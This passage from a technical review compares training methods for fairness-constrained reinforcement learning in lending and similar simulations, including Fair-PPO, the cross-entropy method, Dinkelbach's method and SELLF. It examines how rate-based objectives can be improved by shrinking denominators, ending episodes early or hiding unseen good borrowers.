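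Other recent methods equalize different quantities. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave PPO unchanged but alter the rewards and observations it receives, for example by adjusting an applicant's credit score. They choose the changes so that comparable members of different groups produce similar rewards and next states, which brings the groups' expected returns together. They report better results than strong baselines in lending and college admissions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) also uses PPO in a lending simulation, but aims to reduce the gap between groups in how much their qualifications improve.

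Fair-PPO, from La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, penalizes gaps in rewards rather than rates. It is designed for simulations with several agents. For two groups, the penalty is

$$w_{\text{past}}\,\big|\bar G_1 - \bar G_0\big| + w_{\text{future}}\,\big|\bar V_1(s_t) - \bar V_0(s_t)\big|$$

where $\bar G_g$ is the average total reward of group $g$ in the last episode and $\bar V_g(s_t)$ is the average reward the program expects for its members from now on. With a reward of 1 per loan, the penalty would compare loans per person, regardless of how often people applied.

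Once an episode is over, the first term of the formula is a fixed number, so its gradient is zero and can't be used to update the policy. ELBERT avoids this problem by converting the gap into advantages for individual actions.

La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a game in which agents grow and eat berries, and half the agents can move only every second turn. In an earlier version of the paper, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Fair-PPO reduced the difference in rewards between slow and fast agents by up to 50–60% compared with ordinary PPO. But under the fairest policy, fast agents lost 56% of their rewards and slow agents lost 53%. Halving everyone's rewards would halve the difference without changing each group's share of the total, so leveling down could explain much of the result.

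The 2026 version adds a hospital simulation in which patients with impaired mobility need an escort. With one Fair-PPO policy, the gap was 22% smaller than with ordinary PPO, but the hospital treated 35% fewer patients, 69 a day instead of 106. With two older fairness methods, FEN and SOTO, the gaps were larger, but the hospital treated 223 and 240 patients a day.

### The cross-entropy method

Ratios pose no difficulty if a program scores each episode as a whole after it ends. Lazri and colleagues do this in MAFE with the cross-entropy method. The program keeps a mean and a variance for every parameter in the agents' neural networks. In each round, it draws many sets of parameters from normal distributions with these means and variances, runs one episode with each set, and calculates the complete objective, including the rates and gaps. It then fits new means and variances to the highest-scoring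 sets. When the scores stop improving, the program uses the means as the parameters of the final policy.

The method needs no gradient, so the score can include absolute values, standard deviations or the difference between the highest and lowest rates, with no need to smooth them. It can also include a special rule for groups with no applicants. The method therefore suits MAFE's objective.

The weakness of the cross-entropy method is that it reduces each episode to a single score. A full training run in MAFE's lending simulation produces 4,000 scores from up to 1.6 million steps. If a policy makes an excellent decision at step 10 and a terrible one at step 200, the score reflects only their combined effect. PPO estimates an advantage for each step, so it can make the first decision more likely and the second less likely. The cross-entropy method has to find such differences by trying many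 complete policies, which becomes harder as the networks grow.

Scoring each candidate on one episode also favors erratic policies. Suppose one candidate always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.9 in 30% of episodes and 0.1 in the rest, an average of 0.34. If a candidate needs a score above 0.7 to reach the top group, the program will sometimes keep the second candidate and never the first. Averaging several episodes per candidate reduces this problem but multiplies the computing time. With several episodes, the program can also add up the counts across episodes before dividing, to estimate ELBERT's rates instead of MAFE's.

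### Dinkelbach's method

If the objective is a single ratio, such as the overall approval rate, a designer can replace it with a series of ordinary problems. Choose a number $\lambda$ and find the policy that maximizes

$$\bar N(\pi) - \lambda \bar D(\pi)$$

As with a minimum rate, this quantity is the expected total of a single reward, so standard reinforcement learning can maximize it. The procedure then sets $\lambda$ to the resulting policy's rate, $\bar N/\bar D$, and repeats until the maximum is zero.

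The following invented example has three possible policies.

| Policy | Approvals | Applications | Rate | Score at $\lambda = 0$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.5625$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30 | 100 | 30% | 30 | −20 | −26.25 |
| Y | 60 | 120 | 50% | 60 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Z | 45 | 80 | 56.25% | 45 | 5 | 0 |

At $\lambda = 0$, policy Y has the highest score because it has the most approvals. Its rate of 0.5 becomes the new $\lambda$, and Z then scores highest. With $\lambda$ set to Z's rate of 0.5625, no policy scores above zero, so Z has the highest rate. The stopping rule is sound because, if $\lambda$ is the highest rate, no policy has more than $\lambda \bar D$ approvals, and only the best policy has exactly that many.

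According to *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025), Isbell and Marlow first used this procedure for ratios of linear functions, and Dinkelbach later extended it to other functions. It is a form of Newton's method for solving equations. It usually needs few rounds because it converges superlinearly (*QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees*, 2026), meaning that the error shrinks by a growing factor each round.

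The denominator must not be zero or change sign. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) discusses this condition for a ratio of investment return to risk. The number of applications is never negative, but it can be zero. If a policy leaves the bank with no applicants, its approval rate is undefined, but it still scores zero at every $\lambda$, so it ties with the best policy in the last round.

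Solving a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round takes a lot of computation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Cost-Aware Markov Decision Processes*, Suttle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed two methods that learn from experience to maximize the ratio of long-run average reward to long-run average cost. For an approval rate, the reward would be the number of approvals and the cost would be the number of applications. One method extends Q-learning, and Suttle and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy when it stores a separate value for every combination of state and action in a table. The other trains a policy together with an estimate of its value. They prove that this second method converges when the value estimate is a linear function, but not that the resulting policy is the best one.

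Tian and Yang (2026) combine the idea with PPO in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. They train a language model to write machine-learning programs. Some programs take much longer to run than others, and the training maximizes performance per unit of time. Each program's reward is its performance minus $\lambda$ times its running time, and they estimate $\lambda$ from earlier attempts. With the same time budget, this method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, and by 85.7% on a task called NanoGPT.

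For problems with single decisions instead of long sequences, Tian and Yang also prove that rough estimates are enough to bring $\lambda$ close to the best rate. If every estimate of the rate is within about 5% and the slowest action takes twice as long as the fastest, $\lambda$ ends up between about 10% below and 5% above it.

Dinkelbach's method is closely related to ELBERT's. When $\lambda$ equals the current rate, the quotient rule shows that the gradient of $\bar N - \lambda \bar D$ is $\bar D$ times the gradient of the rate. ELBERT-PO takes a few small steps in this direction and then recalculates the rates, while Dinkelbach's method finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ before updating $\lambda$.

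Dinkelbach's method does not extend to the gap between two rates, because the two ratios have different denominators and no single $\lambda$ fits both. It also does not handle an objective that adds profit to a rate. But a generalized version can maximize the smallest of several ratios, as *Energy-Efficient Power Control* (2015) explains for wireless networks. In each round, the generalized method maximizes the lowest value of $\bar N_g - \lambda \bar D_g$ among the groups, then sets $\lambda$ to the lowest resulting rate. A bank could use this to maximize the approval rate of the worst-off group, with no incentive to level down other groups.

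### Matching the method to the objective

The choice of training method depends mainly on what the designer wants to maximize.

| Objective | Fairness-aware advantage | Cross-entropy method | Dinkelbach's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit minus ELBERT's squared gap | Yes | With several episodes per candidate | No |
| MAFE's sum of profit, rates and penalties, averaged over episodes | No | Yes | No |
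| Overall approval rate (ratio of expected totals) | Yes | With several episodes per candidate | Yes |
| Lowest group's approval rate (ratio of expected totals) | With a smoothed minimum | With several episodes per candidate | Generalized version |

PPO can be used for MAFE's objective if the state includes the running totals and the rates and penalties are given as a reward at the end. PPO then has to assign credit for that reward across up to 400 earlier decisions, so it loses part of its advantage over the cross-entropy method.

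A designer can also use Dinkelbach's method to maximize the overall approval rate under a limit on the gap between groups' rates. In a small simulation, each round of the method is a linear program if the groups' rates must lie in a fixed range. Repeating the method for many ranges finds nearly the highest overall rate that the limit allows, which neither PPO nor the cross-entropy method can guarantee.

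## When the policy changes the denominator

Over an episode, a bank's decisions affect who applies later, who would repay and how long the bank stays in business, all of which change the denominator of an approval rate. A policy can therefore raise a group's rate, or close the gap between two groups, without approving anyone it would otherwise have refused. In a one-off decision, the denominator is fixed because the applications have already been submitted.

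### How a smaller pool raises a rate

A rate rises whenever unsuccessful cases leave the pool. Whether that is good depends on why they left, as in these invented examples.

| Rate | Before | After | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals / applications | 40/100 = 40% | 40/70 = 57% | 30 people who expected a refusal stopped applying |
| Graduates / students who enrolled | 60/100 = 60% | 45/50 = 90% | The college now admits only the 50 safest students |
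| Vaccinations / new infections | 20/40 = 0.5 | 20/25 = 0.8 | Better-targeted vaccinations prevented 15 infections |

In the lending example, the bank makes the same 40 loans as before. Its approval rate looks better only because 30 people have stopped applying.

In the simulation by Palit and colleagues, past approvals affect who applies for loans. When the program had to equalize true positive rates, women gradually stopped applying, and between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. When it had to equalize wealth instead, nearly everyone received one. A true positive rate is calculated only from people who apply, so it did not reflect the women who had stopped. A program also can't easily correct this mistake, because the bank collects no more data on a group once it stops applying. Two policies that would treat the group very differently can then look identical in the bank's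 records.

The college in the second example graduates 15 fewer people than before. Adding the admission rate to the objective with equal weight may not prevent this. If 200 people apply, the open college admits 50% and graduates 60% of those it admits, for a sum of 1.10. The selective college admits 25% and graduates 90% of them, for a sum of 1.15. Multiplying the two rates works better because the product is the share of applicants who graduate, which is 30% for the open college and 22.5% for the selective one.

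With vaccination, a smaller denominator is good, since the vaccine is meant to prevent infections. But the ratio alone doesn't show whether infections fell, so a designer has to look at both totals. A group with 20 vaccinations and 25 infections has the same ratio, 0.8, as a group with 32 vaccinations and 40 infections.

### Supply and demand in ELBERT's experiments

Under ELBERT's training method, the program can improve its objective by changing denominators. The worked example of the gradient showed that the objective improves when the group that is behind submits one fewer application or the group that is ahead submits one more. Xu and colleagues therefore tracked each group's supply and demand during training, and found that the gap closed in a different way in each simulation.

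| Simulation | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Supply rose a lot, demand fell mildly | Rate rose |
| Vaccination, harder version | Supply rose, demand barely changed | Supply fell, demand barely changed |
| Attention allocation, harder version | Demand fell | Demand rose |

In lending, both groups' rates rose, so the smaller gap did not come from leveling down. But the fall in demand is a bad sign. Demand here is the number of applicants who would repay, and each new applicant is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the bank does. If episodes stay the same length, demand can fall only if fewer of the group's applicants would repay. This probably happened because more loans led to more defaults, which lowered credit scores.

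Suppose the bank at first approves 60 of 100 good borrowers in the group, and after training approves 76 of 95. The approval rate rises from 60% to 80%. It would have risen to only 76% if the denominator had stayed at 100, so 4 of the 20 points come from no longer counting people who can no longer repay.

In attention allocation, demand is the number of incidents at a site. Attention catches incidents and makes later ones less frequent, while incidents become more frequent at a site that receives none. In the harder version, one step without attention undoes the effect of 20 to 50 units of attention, depending on the site. A policy can narrow the gap in discovery rates by reducing incidents at the worst-monitored site, but also by letting them increase at the best-monitored site, which is not an improvement. For example, if a site's incidents grow from 25 to 40 and the program still catches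 20, the discovery rate falls from 80% to 50%. ELBERT-PO had the highest reward in this simulation, so it missed the fewest incidents overall, but people at the best-monitored site may have been worse off.

Part of this change may also come from a switch in which sites are plotted. With five sites, Xu and colleagues plot the sites with the highest and lowest rates at each point in training. The sites start with between 12.5 and 30 incidents per step. If the site with 30 replaces the site with 12.5 as the best-monitored site, the plotted demand more than doubles even if demand at both sites stays the same.

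### A reward on the denominator

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ELBERT considers only the ratio of supply to demand, and that in some applications demand itself should not become too small or too large. Their remedy is to add the disadvantaged group's expected demand to the objective:

$$J^{\text{reg}}(\pi) = \eta(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2 + \zeta\, \bar D_1(\pi)$$

The weight $\zeta$ sets how much the program gains from each additional member of the pool. For infections, where a smaller pool is better, $\zeta$ would be negative. Expected demand is an ordinary total, so training needs only one more term in the fairness-aware advantage, $\zeta A^D_{1,t}$. The program already estimates $A^D_{1,t}$.

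Xu and colleagues ran all of their experiments without this term. They saw no dramatic change in the disadvantaged group's demand and concluded that these simulations did not need the term, though others might. This is weak evidence about discouraged applicants, because nobody in their lending simulation can stop applying. They also discuss only the disadvantaged group, so a rise in incidents at the best-monitored site would need a separate term.

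A fixed $\zeta$ is hard to set because the incentive it has to remove shrinks as the approval rates converge. In the earlier example, with approval rates of 40% and 60%, losing one application from group 1 was worth $0.0016\alpha$, so $\zeta$ has to be larger than that. Once the rates reach 49% and 51%, the incentive is only about $0.0002\alpha$. The same $\zeta$ is then about eight times too large, and the program gains from attracting applications that it will refuse. A minimum on the group's total demand avoids this because it is an ordinary constraint, whose multiplier can fall to zero when enough people apply.

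A designer can also choose a denominator that the policy can't influence, such as the group's whole population. Discouraging applicants then can't raise the group's approval rate, although a group that rarely applies for reasons unrelated to the policy will appear badly served.

### Ending the episode early

A bank can also shrink the denominator by going out of business. Suppose 10 people apply at each step of an episode of up to 400 steps. Bank A approves 6 of every 10 applicants and survives to the end, so it makes 2,400 loans from 4,000 applications, an approval rate of 60%. Bank B approves everyone and goes bankrupt after the first step, so it makes 10 loans from 10 applications, a rate of 100%.

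If the objective were the number of loans, bank B would score 2,390 lower than bank A. An approval rate does not penalize bank B for making fewer loans, because ending the episode early removes later applications as well as later approvals. Ending early gives a higher final rate whenever the approval rate over the remaining steps would be lower than the rate so far.

This can happen in MAFE, where Lazri and colleagues end a lending episode as soon as the bank's total losses exceed its total receipts. A bank that approves everyone until then has a perfect approval rate and no approval gap. The profit term discourages this only if it is large enough. If profit and approval rate are added together, a bank with a normalized profit of 0.3 and an approval rate of 0.6 scores 0.9, while a bank that approves everyone and makes almost no profit scores about 1.0. The default rate may not help either,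 because it is undefined if the bank fails before any loan has ended. The trained bank that approved nearly everyone relied on debt relief to limit defaults.

The other MAFE simulations also end if the insurer, employer or university fails financially. An insurer that charged almost nothing could insure nearly everyone for a few steps, go bankrupt, and finish with a nearly perfect insured rate.

ELBERT averages the totals before dividing, which helps only if some episodes are long. If a bank behaves like B in half of its episodes and like A in the rest, MAFE's average of ratios is 80%, while ELBERT's ratio of averages is 2,410/4,010, or about 60%. If the bank behaves like B in every episode, both measures are 100%.

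Summing rewards over time steps can create the opposite incentive. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes a program that chooses ventilator settings and receives up to 1 point at each step for keeping a patient within safe ranges. It could collect more points by keeping the patient on the ventilator longer than necessary. The researchers therefore subtract 1 point per step, so that extra steps can't raise the total. Because this could favor taking patients off too soon, they also add a reward for days without a ventilator, which is smaller if the patient has to go back on one.

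When the measure is a rate, a designer can keep counting applicants after a bankruptcy. The simulation generates the applicants who would have come during the remaining steps and records them all as refused. Bank B's rate is then 10/4,000, or 0.25%. A large one-time penalty for bankruptcy is simpler, but the designer has to choose its size.

### Good borrowers the bank never sees

A bank can't count the denominator for equal opportunity, because it sees repayment only for people it approved. Researchers call such data *selective labels*. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, since the bank knows how many people applied.

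In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues add refused applicants to the denominator if a model predicts that they would have repaid. In terms of counts, their analysis gives

$$\text{measured rate}_g = \text{true rate}_g \times \left(1 - \frac{e_g}{m_g}\right)$$

where $m_g$ is the measured number of good borrowers in group $g$, including the predicted ones, and $e_g$ is the number the model predicts among refused applicants minus the actual number. In the earlier example, the model recognized only 10 of the 20 good borrowers the bank refused, so $e_g$ is −10, $m_g$ is 40, and the true rate of 60% becomes 75%. If the model recognized none of the 20, the measured rate would be 100%. A pessimistic model therefore hides refusals.

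Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a limit $\omega$ if the measured gap and the distortion from the model's errors each stay within $\omega/2$. For example, the true gap stays within 5 percentage points if each is at most 2.5 points. For equal opportunity, both limits have to be somewhat stricter.

To estimate the model's errors on refused applicants, the method weights each previously accepted applicant by how common similar applicants are among the refused relative to the previously accepted. If they are three times as common among the refused, the weight is 3. This works only if every kind of applicant the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance earlier.

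The training method SELLF adds two penalties to PPO. One applies when the measured gap exceeds its limit. The other grows with the weights, which encourages the bank to accept some applicants it would otherwise always refuse. This second penalty is easy to set too high. In one test, setting it too high made the program accept too many people and left a larger true gap than any smaller penalty did.

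In the main lending test, a loan was profitable for the bank only if the chance of repayment was above 80%. Except for SELLF and one version of A-PPO that knew every applicant's true outcome, the methods calculated fairness from granted loans alone. The profits in the table exclude the 1,000 units each program started with.

| Method | True gap in true positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
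| A-PPO | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT-PO | 0.30 | 630 |
| A-PPO with true outcomes | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 246 |
| SELLF with outright refusals | 0.05 | 326 |

ELBERT-PO and ordinary A-PPO behaved much like a program with no fairness goal, because their measured gap was always zero. ELBERT's ratio needs the true number of good borrowers, so the fault lies in the data rather than the ratio. SELLF matched or beat the fully informed program on fairness (the paper's text gives its gap as 0.05 rather than 0.03) and earned more, but it gave up about 60% of PPO's profit. The last version gave up less profit. It refuses anyone whose chance of approval would be below 25%, which is closer to how a bank might behave.

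In a simulation of bail decisions, where fairness meant equally accurate decisions for both groups, the two versions of SELLF had the smallest gaps, at 0.05 and 0.02. In a third simulation, the program chose students for an exam preparation course, and the goal was to equalize the groups' chances of passing. SELLF's gap of 0.12 matched that of the fully informed program, but no method met the limit of 0.05. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that students' starting points and the simulation's dynamics mattered more than the program's decisions.

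Some of the people who receive these additional loans will default, which lowers their credit scores. The bank gets better data, but some borrowers in the group that the constraint is meant to protect end up worse off.

### Equal rates and diverging qualifications

Even with correct counts, the gap in people's ability to repay can grow while the rates stay equal. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 90 would repay in group 0 and 50 in group 1. The bank approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group and nobody else, which satisfies equal opportunity. Group 0 repays 72 loans and group 1 repays 40. If each repayment raises a borrower's score by 10 points, the average score rises by 7.2 points in group 0 and 4 in group 1.

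*Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) argues that long-term fairness should concern people's states, such as their credit scores, rather than the decisions they receive. It measures the difference between groups with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of points that one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

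In a lending simulation, A-PPO kept the gap in true positive rates between groups below 0.1, but the distance between the groups' credit scores grew over time. By the end, that distance was larger under A-PPO than under any other method tested, including ordinary PPO trained without a fairness goal.

Closing the distance also makes equal rates easier to achieve. Hu and colleagues prove that if the chance of approval changes only gradually with the score, the distance limits the gap in approval rates. For example, if each point changes the chance by at most 1 percentage point and the groups are 20 points apart, their approval rates differ by at most 20 percentage points. The result doesn't cover strict cutoffs. If everyone in one group has a score of 649, everyone in the other has 650, and the bank requires 650, the distance is one point but the gap is 100 percentage points.

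Their own method, F-PPO, pursues both goals. It reverses a decision if the opposite one would make recent true positive rates more equal and the policy gave both decisions similar probabilities. It also raises the advantage if the distance between scores shrinks at the next step while the true positive rates are close enough, and lowers it if the distance grows while the rates are too far apart. In lending, F-PPO kept the gap in true positive rates below 0.1, had the smallest distance between scores and earned about as much as the other methods. But it accounts for changes only one step ahead, so Xu and colleagues' objection to A-PPO also applies to F-PPO.

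*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025), by two of the same researchers, takes later steps into account. It adds up each person's changes in qualification over the episode and requires the expected total to be equal for both groups. This total is an ordinary sum with its own Bellman equation, so it raises none of the difficulties of a ratio. The paper divides the gap between groups into three parts:

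- the *direct* effect, from the immediate change in qualifications that a decision causes;
- the *delayed* effect, from the situations that earlier decisions lead people into;
- the *spurious* effect, the gap that would arise even if the bank refused everyone.

In simulated lending, training changed the direct effect more than the delayed one. The method also produced smaller gaps in qualification gains than PPO, A-PPO and the part of F-PPO that targets credit scores. However, equal gains don't close an existing gap. If one group starts at 600 points and the other at 700, and both gain 50, they are still 100 points apart. The paper therefore offers a second version that counts the initial difference as part of the gap.

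None of this requires a designer to give up rates. A program can receive a reward for people's states alongside the penalty for unequal rates, for example by maximizing

$$\eta(\pi) - \alpha\, b(\pi)^2 - \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t W_t\right]$$

where $W_t$ is the distance between the groups' credit scores at step $t$ and $\kappa$ is its weight. If the state includes both groups' distributions of scores, the last term is an ordinary expected total, and ELBERT-PO can handle it in the same way as profit.

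The distance can also shrink because the better-off group's scores fall, so this term may reward leveling down. Rewarding the disadvantaged group's average score instead avoids that. The bank then gains from a loan the borrower is likely to repay and loses from one that will probably end in default, even if both would improve the group's approval rate equally.
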